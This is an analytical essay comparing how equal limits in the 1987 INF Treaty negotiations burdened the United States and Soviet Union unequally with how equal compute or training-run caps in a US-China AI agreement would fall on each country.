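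In mid-1982 Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, proposed a compromise to his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, during a walk. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, the Soviet Union could keep 90 SS-20s in Asia, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. An American cruise missile launcher held four missiles and an SS-20 carried three warheads, so equal launchers meant 300 American warheads in Europe against 225 Soviet. The percentage cuts in the table are close because the two sides later had similar numbers of launchers in Europe. Neither government accepted the deal. The Office of the Secretary of Defense objected that it would bar American ballistic missiles from Europe while Soviet ones stayed.

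The American offers of 1983 show how much an equal ceiling favors the side whose holdings it matches. Washington proposed 450 warheads each, then 420. By November 1987 it had 429 in the field, so the lower ceiling would have required it to remove nine warheads and the Soviet Union to remove 860. (Measured against the 572 it planned in 1983, the United States would have given up 152.) Of the proposals compared here, only the Soviet counteroffer of equal reductions would have made the United States give up a larger share of its warheads than the Soviet Union, leaving it with none and the Soviet Union with 708. A Chinese delegation could copy the American method and propose an equal compute ceiling close to what China already has.

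In October 1985 Gorbachev suggested that the Soviet Union might go down to 243 SS-20s in Europe, while the United States kept 100 to 120 cruise missiles for a limited time. The Soviet Union still had 243 there two years later, so by the 1987 count the offer would have required it to give up only its SS-4s. At the end of 1985 the United States proposed 140 launchers each in Europe, with proportionate reductions in Asia. The 140 Soviet SS-20 launchers would have carried 420 warheads. The 140 American launchers could have carried anywhere from 236 to 488, depending on the mix chosen from NATO's planned 116 cruise missile launchers and 108 Pershing IIs.

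According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, the two leaders agreed at Reykjavik in October 1986 on 100 warheads each. Bohlen and colleagues write "launchers", which would have allowed 300 Soviet warheads and up to 400 American. Warheads are more likely, since the same history says that the American draft treaty of March 1987 allowed each side 100 warheads. The Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s, all in Asia, and the United States would have had to keep its missiles on its own territory. A Pershing II could not have reached Moscow from there, but the SS-20s could still have hit Japan and China. Japanese officials complained that Europe would gain while Japan remained under threat. The Soviet Union could also have moved the missiles back west quickly. In July 1987 Gorbachev gave up the last 100 warheads.

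### The right to match

The formula gives what each side must remove. When a limit is above zero, what the smaller side may build also matters. American negotiators insisted that both sides have the same right to build, even where the United States had nothing to match the Soviet force.

Shorter-range missiles were the extreme case. The Soviet Union had deployed 387 and the United States none. When Secretary of State George Shultz visited Moscow in April 1987, Gorbachev proposed eliminating the whole class. Shultz held to the American position that any limit had to be equal and had to include the right to build up to it. He insisted on that right despite Gorbachev's offer because Washington had not yet settled with its allies whether to accept zero. Under any other limit, a treaty without it would have legally entitled the Soviet Union to keep its lead.

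The right also had some practical value. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* lists an American Pershing IB among the missiles that had been tested but never deployed, with none in stock. Its single stage has the same length, diameter and weight as the first stage of a Pershing II, so the United States could probably have built a shorter-range force by removing the second stage from missiles it already owned. That threat affected the allies as much as Moscow. As Bohlen and colleagues explain, if the Europeans had rejected a limit of zero on shorter-range missiles, they would have had to accept new American missiles to offset the Soviet ones. They had just been through years of protest over the Pershing II and the cruise missile. NATO's foreign ministers backed the elimination of both classes in June 1987, and Reagan proposed it on 15 June.

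This insistence on equality goes back to the first agreement on strategic arms. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze each side's missile launchers at roughly the numbers it had or was building. The United States could have 1,054 launchers on land and 710 on submarines, while the Soviet Union could have about 1,600 and 950. The United States had more bombers and more warheads per missile, which the agreement did not limit, so it was not weaker overall. Many senators still disliked the lower numbers. When Congress approved the agreement that September, it adopted an amendment by Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State. In the Jackson amendment, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

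The next agreements set equal limits, as the amendment had requested. At Vladivostok in 1974, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev settled on 2,400 missiles and bombers each, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 also set equal totals. That same year, NATO adopted its rule of equal ceilings and rights for the INF talks. The amendment did not legally bind Shultz, because it covered only intercontinental weapons and was worded as a request, but every later administration knew from it what the Senate would look for first.

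A freeze on compute would give China a lower limit than the United States, as the 1972 agreement gave the United States a lower limit than the Soviet Union, but the gap would be much larger. In 1972 the United States could also point to its bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit. China has no comparable reserve of uncounted compute, unless it hides one. Beijing could use Jackson's argument against a freeze almost word for word, whatever it decided about other terms.

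### An equal ceiling on chips

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. That ratio lies between the estimates of 14 to 1 by ownership and 7 to 1 by location.

| Rule | United States gives up | China gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 50 | 50 (50%) | 0 | 50 and 10, and China may add 40 |
| Ceiling of 5 | 95 (95%) | 5 (50%) | 5 and 5 |
| Equal cut of 50 percent | 50 (50%) | 5 (50%) | 50 and 5 |
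| Freeze | 0 | 0 | 100 and 10 for as long as it lasts |

The ceiling of 50 and the equal percentage cut would reduce US compute by the same amount but affect China very differently. Under the ceiling, China keeps its 10 units and has the right to reach parity, whereas the percentage cut halves its compute and leaves it with a tenth as much as the United States. Because the US reduction is the same, an American negotiator might assume that the two options are close substitutes.

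Under a freeze, both sides keep the compute they have but give up growth. If each would otherwise have doubled its compute in the next year, the United States forgoes 100 units and China 10. China also loses any chance to catch up while the freeze lasts, and the size of that loss depends on how fast it would have closed the gap. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, an online projection, puts China's share of world AI compute at about 11 percent, measured by electric power, and assumes it will reach about 15 percent by 2031. If that is right, a freeze would make China give up about four percentage points of share over five years, which is a smaller loss than the phrase "permanent second place" suggests.

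A ceiling can also sit above both holdings and wait for them to grow. The time a side takes to reach it is

years to ceiling = doubling time in years × log₂(C ÷ current holdings)

With a ceiling of 200 units and both sides doubling every year, the United States reaches the ceiling after 1 year and China after about 4.3. Between those dates, the ceiling restrains only the United States. When China reaches it, the United States would have had 2,000 units without the agreement, so it has given up 1,800 units while China has given up none.

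The interval of 3.3 years between the two dates is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the initial ratio, here 10, so it does not depend on the ceiling. If negotiators raise an equal ceiling to soften it, the United States has to stop later, but the burden is still one-sided for 3.3 years, until China reaches the ceiling too.

### The same rules with estimated holdings

Epoch AI's ownership figures for the end of 2025 give the United States about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 1 million. The American figure is a minimum because it covers only the five largest owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that another 3.36 million chips in the same data belong to smaller companies and unknown owners outside China. If all of those were American, the American cut would be about 3.4 million larger under a ceiling of either 7 million or 500,000, and about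 1.7 million larger under the equal percentage cut.

| Rule | United States (14 million) | China (1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 7 million | gives up 7 million (50%) | gives up nothing, may add 6 million |
| Ceiling of 500,000 | gives up 13.5 million (96%) | gives up 500,000 (50%) |
| Equal cut of 50 percent | gives up 7 million | gives up 500,000 |
| Freeze | forgoes about 22 million in the first year | forgoes about 1.6 million |
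| Ceiling of 28 million | reaches it after about 9 months | reaches it after about 3.5 years |

The last two rows assume that both countries' holdings grow 2.6-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's stock. A ceiling of 28 million is twice what the United States held at the end of 2025, but at that rate it would have reached the ceiling in September 2026. If negotiators had set this limit using the year-end data and signed it in December 2026, the United States would have had to reduce its holdings.

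Uncertainty about how much compute China has matters most when the ceiling is low. ChinaTalk's broader estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Under a ceiling of 2 million, China could be anywhere from 200,000 below the limit to 2.8 million above it, and would have to give up any excess. Under a ceiling of 7 million, China would give up nothing even at the top of the range, and the American cut would be much larger than the uncertainty in China's total.

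Assuming equal growth is generous to China. If China added only Huawei's 2026 output of about 880,000 H100-equivalents each year and got no foreign chips, it would need about 31 years to go from 1 million to 28 million. An equal ceiling would give China the right to match the United States, much as Shultz's position gave the United States the right to shorter-range missiles. But the United States could have filled its missile quota with hardware it already owned, while China would need chips that American export controls keep from it. If those controls stayed in place, the ceiling would give China legal parity but not actual parity.

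### Limiting new chips

Negotiators could also leave existing chips alone and limit new ones, but the wording of such a rule could shift most of the burden from one country to the other. Suppose each country may produce 500,000 H100-equivalents a year. If the treaty assigns chips to the country of the company that designs them, Nvidia alone would have to give up more than 22 million of its planned 2026 output, and Huawei 380,000. If the treaty counts only chips made on national soil, Huawei's cut stays the same, but the American total includes only the fraction of Nvidia's output made in US factories, because Nvidia's main manufacturer is Taiwanese. A limit on "domestic production" would therefore fall mostly on China, even though the term sounds neutral.

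A limit on what each country may install avoids the problem, and it has an interesting property. Chips wear out or become obsolete after a few years, so a country that can install a fixed number each year ends up with a stock of

long-run holdings = yearly additions × service life

If each country may add 1 million H100-equivalents a year and chips last five years, each ends up with 5 million. The American stock falls from 14 million as old chips retire, and the Chinese stock rises from 1 million. If the existing chips are evenly spread in age, both get there in about five years. American chips are mostly new, so the decline would start later and then go faster. The result is the same as an equal ceiling of 5 million, but neither country has to destroy working chips.

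The United States would still bear almost all of the burden, since it would install only 1 million H100-equivalents in a year when its companies wanted many times more. But those companies would forgo new purchases, not scrap chips they had already paid for. The INF Treaty offers no close parallel, because Article IV set a deadline for destroying existing missiles instead of letting them age out. China would benefit only if it could obtain 1 million H100-equivalents a year, which is slightly more than Huawei makes now and far more than Huawei could make without foreign memory.

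### Why zero is not available for chips

The INF negotiators avoided unequal percentage cuts by setting the limit at zero. They could do this because a Pershing II or an SS-20 has one use, and each side had other weapons that could do much of the same job. AI chips have many uses, so banning them would shut down services that have little to do with the danger the ban is meant to address. About half of OpenAI's compute goes to serving its users, who number about a billion according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI is unusually focused on frontier models. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers.

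It would also be hard to define which chips had to be eliminated. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. They concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The 1987 memorandum could describe each type of missile by its dimensions, down to the centimeter. A treaty that set AI chips at zero would need a definition broad enough to cover hardware that engineers could adapt, and that definition would also cover much of ordinary computing.

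START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is a closer model for a positive ceiling. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and Scher and colleagues write that each side had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The cuts were similar in size because the two arsenals were. An equal ceiling on holdings of 14 million and 1 million cannot produce similar cuts at any positive level low enough to require them.

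A treaty could still set a limit of zero on some uses of chips. The INF Treaty left missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometers untouched and set a limit of zero only for the band below that. A cap on the size of training runs works the same way. It bans all runs above a certain size, so both countries give up 100 percent of the runs they would have made in that band.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

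The MIRI draft is built on this idea. It sets no ceiling on the number of chips a country may own. Its main limits apply to the number of operations in a training run and to the size of a group of chips that may run without monitoring:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | needs a report in advance and approval, and may use only listed methods |
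| Training run below 10²² FLOP | free |
| Linked or co-located chips above 16 H100-equivalents | only in declared facilities under monitoring |
| Yearly production of AI chips | the governing council may set a limit |

Article IV of the draft requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The commentary printed after it says that these runs need a report but no approval. Anyone who uses the draft as a starting point has to choose between the two rules.

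Sixteen H100s, used efficiently, take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold but would find the upper one impractical to reach. The draft counts either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers can't lower their count by using a lower-precision number format.

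Scher and colleagues leave existing chips in use to keep the economic value of running existing models. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement could start a large run quickly, whereas one that had first given up its chips and factories might need a decade or more to rebuild. The possible limit on yearly production is meant to stop the stockpile from growing so large that a breakout becomes even faster. It would allow replacements and "modest expansion", but the draft gives no figure.

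The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is low enough to bind both countries. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The gap in chips would hardly affect what each side could train under this limit, because both would have enough chips for the largest permitted run. A million H100s working together at 40 percent of their peak rate would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes, and 14 million would take 3 minutes.

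The two sides would be far from equal in other ways, and the draft's equal wording would favor whichever was ahead when it took effect. The draft lets both sides keep running models they trained before that date, but restricts further training of those models. American developers would keep the strongest existing models, and no Chinese developer could train a larger one to catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. A very low cap on training runs would largely freeze that lead, though China could still use any American model whose weights are public. The United States would also keep 14 times as many chips for running models. The INF Treaty, by contrast, both banned new missiles and required the destruction of old ones.

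A higher cap moves the burden back to the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, and the four thresholds they list, all from 2025, range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A million H100s running at 40 percent of peak would need 29 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. To exceed that limit, China would have to put nearly every chip its companies own into one run for a month, while the American companies could do it in two days with their combined stock. A cap at 10²⁷ would therefore restrain mainly American developers for now. Choosing between the lowest and highest of these thresholds, which differ by a factor of a thousand, also means choosing which country bears the burden.

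| Equal rule | Who bears most of it | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stock cap below both holdings | United States, in units and in percent | disappears |
| Stock cap between the two holdings | United States alone | shrinks if China can get chips |
| Equal percentage cut | United States in units, equal in percent | stays the same as a ratio |
| Freeze | United States in growth forgone, China in rank | stays the same |
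| Equal limit on new chips installed | United States | shrinks slowly |
| Training-run cap near 10²⁴ FLOP | both | mostly stays, in existing models and in chips |
| Training-run cap near 10²⁷ FLOP | United States, for now | shrinks in models, stays in chips |

### Moving the number afterwards

A fixed threshold becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. To keep the same ability out of reach, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.2 × 10²² after four, close to the level at which the draft lets anyone train freely. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. In an emergency, it allows the head of its technical body to lower a threshold immediately for thirty days. Keeping the change longer requires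 approval from the governing council, where the United States and China each have a veto. In this respect, the draft gives the two countries equal rights in the full sense that Jackson wanted, regardless of what each holds.

The 2026 literature says more about how a limit would work over time than about its size. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) restated the MIRI plan with a ban above "a specified compute threshold". Finke's scheme would hold the limit on training compute for a fixed period while a new organization works out the conditions for safe development. The parties would raise the limit in steps when those conditions are met. The paper's firmest number is a four-month notice period for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. None of these proposals is close to adoption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international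 proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation, and says they depend on technical checks that are not yet good enough.

Raising an equal limit, like setting one, affects the two sides unequally, because an increase benefits only a side that the old limit was holding back. If the two countries had agreed on 28 million H100-equivalents and raised the limit to 56 million after two years, the United States could have expanded at once, while China, still well below the original limit, would have gained nothing it could use. If the treaty instead barred any increase until both sides had reached the limit, China could delay American growth by building slowly. A drafter could tie the first increase to a date and later ones to China's actual holdings, which would limit the wait without restoring the whole gap in one step.

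## Deciding what the limit counts and what it leaves out

A government that cannot get a more favorable limit can ask for a more favorable definition of what the limit counts. The INF Treaty's limits were zero, and they would still have been zero if the negotiators had left one missile type, the SS-23, off the list. But the Soviet Union would then have destroyed 1,607 missiles instead of 1,846, or 1.9 for each American missile destroyed instead of 2.2.

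The SS-23 was one of five disputes about what the ban should cover.

| Decision | Who wanted it | Whom it favored |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the whole world, not only Europe | Japan, China, South Korea and Reagan | Asian countries and the United States |
| Leave out British and French forces | United States, Britain, France | United States and its allies |
| Leave out missiles launched from ships and aircraft | United States and its allies | mainly the United States |
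| Leave out West Germany's Pershing IAs, which Bonn then scrapped | United States and West Germany (leaving them out), Soviet Union (scrapping them) | Soviet Union, in the end |
| Include the SS-23 | United States | United States |

### Europe or the whole world

At one stage Moscow offered to remove all its intermediate-range missiles from Europe but none from Asia. Edward Rowny, an arms control adviser to Reagan, says in his recollections for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japanese officials strongly opposed this when he visited Japan. On his return, he learned that the Japanese prime minister had already cabled Reagan to ask that the missiles be eliminated worldwide. Reagan agreed, although Shultz argued that this would put the treaty at risk.

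Rowny later gave Asian governments much of the credit. He said Soviet officials had indicated that appeals from China, Japan and South Korea "had some effect", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Aide Hails Asian Role on Nuclear Treaty*. He was thanking those governments at the time, so he may have overstated their influence. Washington may also have been less eager than he implies. In the National Security Archive's summary of a Politburo meeting on 16 April 1987, Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, complained that the Americans wanted to keep their 100 warheads and opposed a global zero.

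Under the wider scope, both sides gave up missiles that a ban covering only Europe could have spared. Richter places about a third of the Soviet systems, or roughly 600, east of the Urals, and 402 American missiles, nearly half the American total, in the United States. The Soviet group included 162 SS-20s ready to fire, while the American missiles were a reserve that posed no threat from where they were.

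### British and French forces

Britain's main interest in the talks was to keep its own nuclear weapons out of them. According to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), a collection of essays by historians, the British government supported a zero option that it privately hoped would never happen, in return for American help in keeping British weapons out. In 1982 the British ambassador in Moscow suggested that British and Soviet experts compare their missile figures. The government refused, partly because such talks could draw Britain into the negotiations.

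Counting an ally's weapons under an equal ceiling reduces a country's own allowance one for one:

American allowance = ceiling − allied forces

If the ceiling were 300 and the 200 weapons held by US allies counted toward the American total, for example, the Soviet Union could have 300 weapons and the United States 100. Moscow could call this equal because each side would face 300 weapons, while Washington could call it unequal because the two signatories would have different rights.

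At a ceiling of zero, the formula gives the United States a negative allowance, which is impossible, so counting British and French forces would have required Britain and France to disarm. Gorbachev's disarmament plan of January 1986 did ask Britain, France and China to freeze their arsenals at a later stage. At Reykjavik that October, he dropped the issue from the INF talks, which gave the United States an advantage that doesn't appear in the treaty's missile counts.

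### Ships and aircraft

The treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, so the United States had to destroy the truck-launched version of the Tomahawk but could keep the Navy's version on ships. Article VII also allowed either side to test a sea-launched or air-launched cruise missile from land, if the launcher was fixed, built only for tests, and visibly different from launchers for ground-launched missiles (Reagan Library).

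Western governments had worked for years to confine the talks to ground-launched missiles, while early Soviet proposals also counted aircraft. In May 1987 the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, nearly reopened the question by accident. He called for talks on all weapons with ranges up to 1,000 kilometers, and his own foreign ministry warned that this could bring in nuclear artillery and bombs. The exclusion applied to both sides, but it helped the United States more because it had a proven cruise missile at sea and allies with air bases near Soviet territory. (Russia later complained about the sea-launched missiles.)

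### West Germany's Pershing IAs

West Germany's air force owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, whose nuclear warheads were in American custody. In late April 1987 the Soviet delegation in Geneva demanded that the missiles be eliminated too. Washington and Bonn replied that the talks covered only American and Soviet weapons.

In July Shevardnadze told a West German delegation in Moscow that his government felt cheated, because the Americans said the missiles were German and the Germans said the warheads were American. Both statements were true, so a working nuclear weapon could fall outside a treaty between the two countries that controlled all the warheads. Shevardnadze asked whether it would help if Moscow gave up its last 100 warheads in Asia, and Gorbachev gave them up two weeks later.

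The exclusion might also have let banned missiles return under another country's ownership. After NATO accepted the double zero in June, the U.S. Defense Department proposed converting Pershing IIs into shorter-range Pershing IBs and giving them to West Germany, according to the National Security Archive. The United States would otherwise have had to destroy these missiles, but removing a stage and transferring them would have made them legal.

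On 18 August the Soviet ambassador visited Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, who was on holiday in France, and suggested that Bonn act on its own initiative. Eight days later Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle its Pershing IAs if the INF Treaty took effect. Gassert and colleagues write that Kohl consulted no ally and surprised Washington. In his memoirs, Reagan describes making a private plea to Kohl beforehand. Both accounts can be right if few American officials knew of the plea.

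The statement let the United States keep to its principle of not negotiating over an ally's weapons, while the Soviet Union still got the missiles removed. West Germany lost little militarily, because the missiles would have reached the end of their service life in the early 1990s. But Kohl's Bavarian coalition partner was so angry that it kept its ministers out of the cabinet for some weeks.

A promise outside the treaty also had weaknesses. INF inspectors had no right to watch the Pershing IAs being scrapped. Washington would not commit in writing to destroying the warheads, and offered only an assurance that it would not use them in another configuration. The exclusion also covered shorter-range missiles of Soviet design held by East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria. Richter writes that these countries and West Germany scrapped their missiles by their own decisions between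 1991 and 2002. West Germany had finished by late 1991, so the last missiles scrapped belonged to former Soviet allies.

### The SS-23

Soviet negotiators said the SS-23, which they called the Oka, had a range of 400 kilometers, 100 kilometers below the treaty's lower limit. In April 1987 Shultz told Gorbachev that if the missile did not count, the United States would have to deploy something similar in Europe. Gorbachev agreed to include it, over his military's strong objections.

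Soviet documents later showed that the Americans had reason to insist. A briefing paper for a meeting of senior officials on 16 October 1987 gave the missile's real capability as up to 600 kilometers. The paper mentions a modified version, so it is unclear whether the basic missile could fly that far. It recommended not telling the Americans about the longer range. Moscow's figure of 400 kilometers accurately reflected the missile's tests, but Washington reasonably suspected that it could fly farther.

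The treaty deals with this problem in two ways. Article III lists the SS-23 by name, so its range does not matter. Article VII defines the range of any unlisted ballistic missile as the longest distance it has flown in tests. The SS-23 would have been legal under that rule alone. For unlisted cruise missiles, the treaty uses the distance the missile could fly before running out of fuel, which is harder to understate by testing cautiously.

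The October paper also suggested lowering the limit from 500 kilometers to 400. That would have justified including the SS-23, but it would also have covered the planned successor to Lance, a short-range American missile. The final text kept 500, so the United States could still replace Lance, although the 100-kilometer difference meant little to a town in the missile's path.

### What each side could still do

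The treaty removed only about 3 or 4 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could still cover the SS-20s' targets with intercontinental missiles. Article VI allowed either party to build a missile outside the banned ranges with a stage that looked like one from a banned missile, as long as the two stages were not interchangeable. In practice this protected the SS-25, a new Soviet intercontinental missile which had a stage resembling one of the SS-20's.

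If the Soviet Union used these long-range missiles as substitutes, each warhead it aimed at Hamburg would be one fewer for targets in the United States. Gorbachev was also proposing to halve both sides' long-range arsenals. The Soviet Union could still cover Europe and Asia, but it would have fewer warheads to spare for them if the two sides agreed to that cut.

The United States kept its sea-launched cruise missiles, aircraft and long-range missiles. A paper at the Reagan Library sets out the administration's case that NATO would still have enough nuclear weapons for "flexible response", its strategy of answering an attack in gradually stronger steps. Some European officials were less sure. Michael Quinlan, a senior British defense official, had argued years earlier that NATO needed something between battlefield weapons and America's strategic forces, because a president might hesitate to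 jump from one to the other. A missile fired from Montana could hit the same Soviet base as a Pershing II, but allies doubted that a president would fire it to defend them.

Weapons with ranges below 500 kilometers also stayed legal. NATO had 88 Lance systems, and the Warsaw Pact had sixteen times as many weapons in that class. This part of the boundary clearly favored the Soviet Union, and West Germany bore the burden, since most of these weapons would have landed on German soil in a war. West German conservatives said that the shorter the range, the deader the Germans. A boundary negotiated between two countries can place part of the burden on a third that has no part in the negotiations.

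### The same choices for compute

An equal compute cap would raise similar questions. Each row assumes that both countries accept the same number.

| What the cap might leave out | Effect of leaving it out | Effect of counting it |
|---|---|---|
| Running finished models | United States keeps its larger capacity to use AI | burdens the United States more |
| Processors other than AI chips | United States bears nearly all the burden | probably moves some of it to China |
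| Military and state facilities | burdens the United States, if China shelters more under the exemption | removes that advantage |
| Allies' capacity | gives the United States an uncounted reserve | burdens the United States more |
| Existing chips | preserves the American lead in stock | burdens the United States more |

**Training or running.** A cap on training alone, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, favors the United States because the country has far more chips for running models. A cap that also covered running would take away more American capacity, including chips that serve ordinary users. Training and running are also hard to separate. A developer can run one model to produce data for training another, so the same computation could count as either. A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. If a cap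 leaves out running, the country with more chips can recover some of what it loses in training.

If a treaty counted only chips at least as powerful as an H100, most of Huawei's output could escape the cap while nearly all of Nvidia's counted. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply that the average Huawei chip has about 0.6 times the computing power of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9 times. Lowering the threshold to half an H100 would include the average Huawei chip. The SS-23 dispute raised the same problem, and a manufacturer could copy the Soviet approach by selling a chip with part of its capacity switched off. Drafters could also borrow the INF Treaty's solution by naming every known type and keeping a performance test for later ones. That test should measure a chip's full capacity, including any part that is switched off.

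Counting all processors would remove the need for a threshold, but the cap would then cover phones, office computers and ordinary servers. China's share of those is probably larger than its one-tenth share of the world's AI compute, so some of the burden would shift to China. The cap would also restrict much activity unrelated to advanced AI.

**Military and state facilities.** The INF Treaty included an equal exemption that the two sides used unequally. Each could keep up to 35 launchers for research rockets at sites closed to inspectors, and Richter counts 30 such rockets on the American side in 1987 and 5 on the Soviet side. An exemption for government data centers could also be unequal, favoring China, because most American compute belongs to private companies, while Beijing could more easily move capacity into state hands or relabel it. Washington could respond by contracting with its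 own companies, so the advantage might not last. Any agreement may require an exemption anyway, because the American military would probably object to opening its data centers as strongly as the Chinese military would.

A cap could apply to each company instead of each country. If each company could own at most 1 million H100-equivalents, the five largest American owners could keep up to 5 million of their 14 million. A national cap of 1 million would leave the whole country with 1 million, so counting by company could spare the United States 4 million without changing the number in the treaty. The burden would still fall on the United States, because China has about 1 million in all and would give up nothing in either case. A country with more companies could also own more compute under a company cap, so either government could loosen the cap by splitting a company up.

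**Allies.** About 18 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in neither the United States nor China. A treaty would have to count it or leave it out, the same choice the INF negotiators faced with British and French missiles. Counting all of it on the American side would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute, by location, from about 7 to 1 to 9 to 1, and an equal ceiling would then require larger American cuts. The 9 to 1 ratio is an upper limit because many of these countries are not American allies. Leaving these countries out favors the United States, but only for a while if they keep building. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next developer outside the two countries would catch up in a couple of years. An allied government could promise to limit its own chips once the treaty takes effect, as Kohl did with West Germany's missiles. The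 promise would need to include inspection, which Kohl's lacked.

For data centers abroad, counting chips by owner would burden the United States more, and counting them by user would burden China more.

The INF Treaty counted all existing missiles of the types it covered, including those in storage and the 84 Soviet cruise missiles that had never entered service. A compute treaty that exempted existing chips would favor the United States. If both countries' stocks grow 2.6-fold a year, moving the cutoff date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 would exempt another 22 million American H100-equivalents and 1.6 million Chinese ones. That would give American negotiators a reason to delay and companies in both countries a reason to buy chips early.

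### Better methods as the permitted weapon

The closest counterpart to the weapons that the INF Treaty left alone is improvement in algorithms, the methods that developers use to train models. A compute cap does not count them, and they can replace chips:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of methods

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in training methods. At that rate, a training run can match one nine times as large from two years earlier. If a country halves its compute, better methods make up the loss in less than eight months. A cut from 14 million H100-equivalents to 500,000, a factor of 28, takes about three years to offset.

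The rate looks much higher when one developer is catching up with another. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States leads 16-fold in training compute and by six and a half months in models. If American compute grows 2.6-fold a year, it was about 1.7 times smaller six and a half months ago. Chinese developers would then be matching the American models of that time with roughly a tenth of the compute the United States had then, an efficiency gain of about 60-fold a year. With McGuire's gap of eight months, the gain is about 25-fold. These figures overstate what better methods achieve alone, because they compare national totals instead of single training runs and include the benefit of distillation from American models. The low figure of 3-fold is a better guide to how fast the leading models would improve under a cap, since their developers have nobody ahead to copy. The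 higher figures suggest how fast a country with fewer chips might close a gap.

If both countries improved their methods at the same rate, the balance between them would stay where the cap set it, but both would have more capable models than the drafters intended. The INF Treaty could work despite the substitutes it allowed because its purpose was to remove a particular threat in Europe and Asia. A compute cap meant to hold back AI everywhere would lose its effect as methods improved, even if neither side cheated.

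Which country benefits more from this loophole depends on what else the treaty limits. Finding better methods takes many experiments, which require chips. Suppose a treaty banned only large training runs and left runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted. A million H100s at 40 percent of their peak rate could supply enough compute for about 3,500 runs of that size a day, and 14 million could supply enough for about 48,000. Under that treaty, the United States would keep most of its advantage in research. An equal cap on each country's stock of chips would remove that advantage and leave the two countries to compete on the skill of their researchers.

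Scher and colleagues try to close the loophole by restricting research, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They argue this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. The INF Treaty had no comparable restriction. Both sides gave up flight tests, but those require a missile and a test range, while a researcher can work out part of a new training method on paper.

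A research ban would also shift the burden toward China. Chinese developers have fewer chips and rely more on better methods to make up for the shortage. A treaty that froze methods but let both countries keep their chips would restrict China's main substitute for chips while preserving America's main advantage. Beijing would have good reason to refuse such a ban unless the United States also agreed to reduce its number of chips.

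## Ordering the reductions and checking them

The two countries took three years to destroy 2,692 missiles, and for most of that time both still had missiles they could fire. Although both would end at zero, destroying the missiles in the wrong order could have given one country an advantage for months.

Destroying missiles one for one would have been a bad approach, because the Soviet Union would still have had 212 intermediate-range missiles when the United States destroyed its 677th and last. If those 212 were all SS-20s, they could have carried 636 warheads. Richter explains that the parties instead agreed that each could cut at its own pace, as long as both were under the same limits by the same dates.

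### The limits at month 29

The treaty set interim limits, in warheads, for 1 November 1990, 29 months after it entered into force. An SS-20 counted as three and an American missile as one, so the same limits allowed different numbers of missiles.

| Limit at month 29 | Soviet Union could keep | United States could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed launchers for 171 warheads | 57 SS-20 launchers | for example, 71 Pershing II and 25 cruise missile launchers |
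| Deployed missiles for 180 warheads | 60 SS-20s | 180 missiles |
| All launchers for 200 warheads | 66 SS-20 launchers | for example, 100 Pershing II and 25 cruise missile launchers |
| All missiles for 200 warheads | 66 SS-20s | 200 missiles |

All of these numbers had to be zero by month 36. Without the limits on totals, either army could have met the limits on deployed weapons by moving missiles into storage, then brought the missiles back later.

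Another rule protected the Soviet Union from the order in which the United States might cut. At month 29, ballistic missiles could not make up a larger share of a country's intermediate-range missiles than they had in November 1987. For the United States that share was 36 percent, so it could keep at most 71 Pershing IIs in a force of 200. Without the rule, it could have scrapped its slow cruise missiles first and kept the fast missiles that worried Moscow most. The rule had no effect on the Soviet Union, because all its listed types were ballistic. (Richter writes that the United States could still have fielded all 120 deployed Pershing IIs at this point, but that would have broken the ratio rule. By his account it had cut them to 66.)

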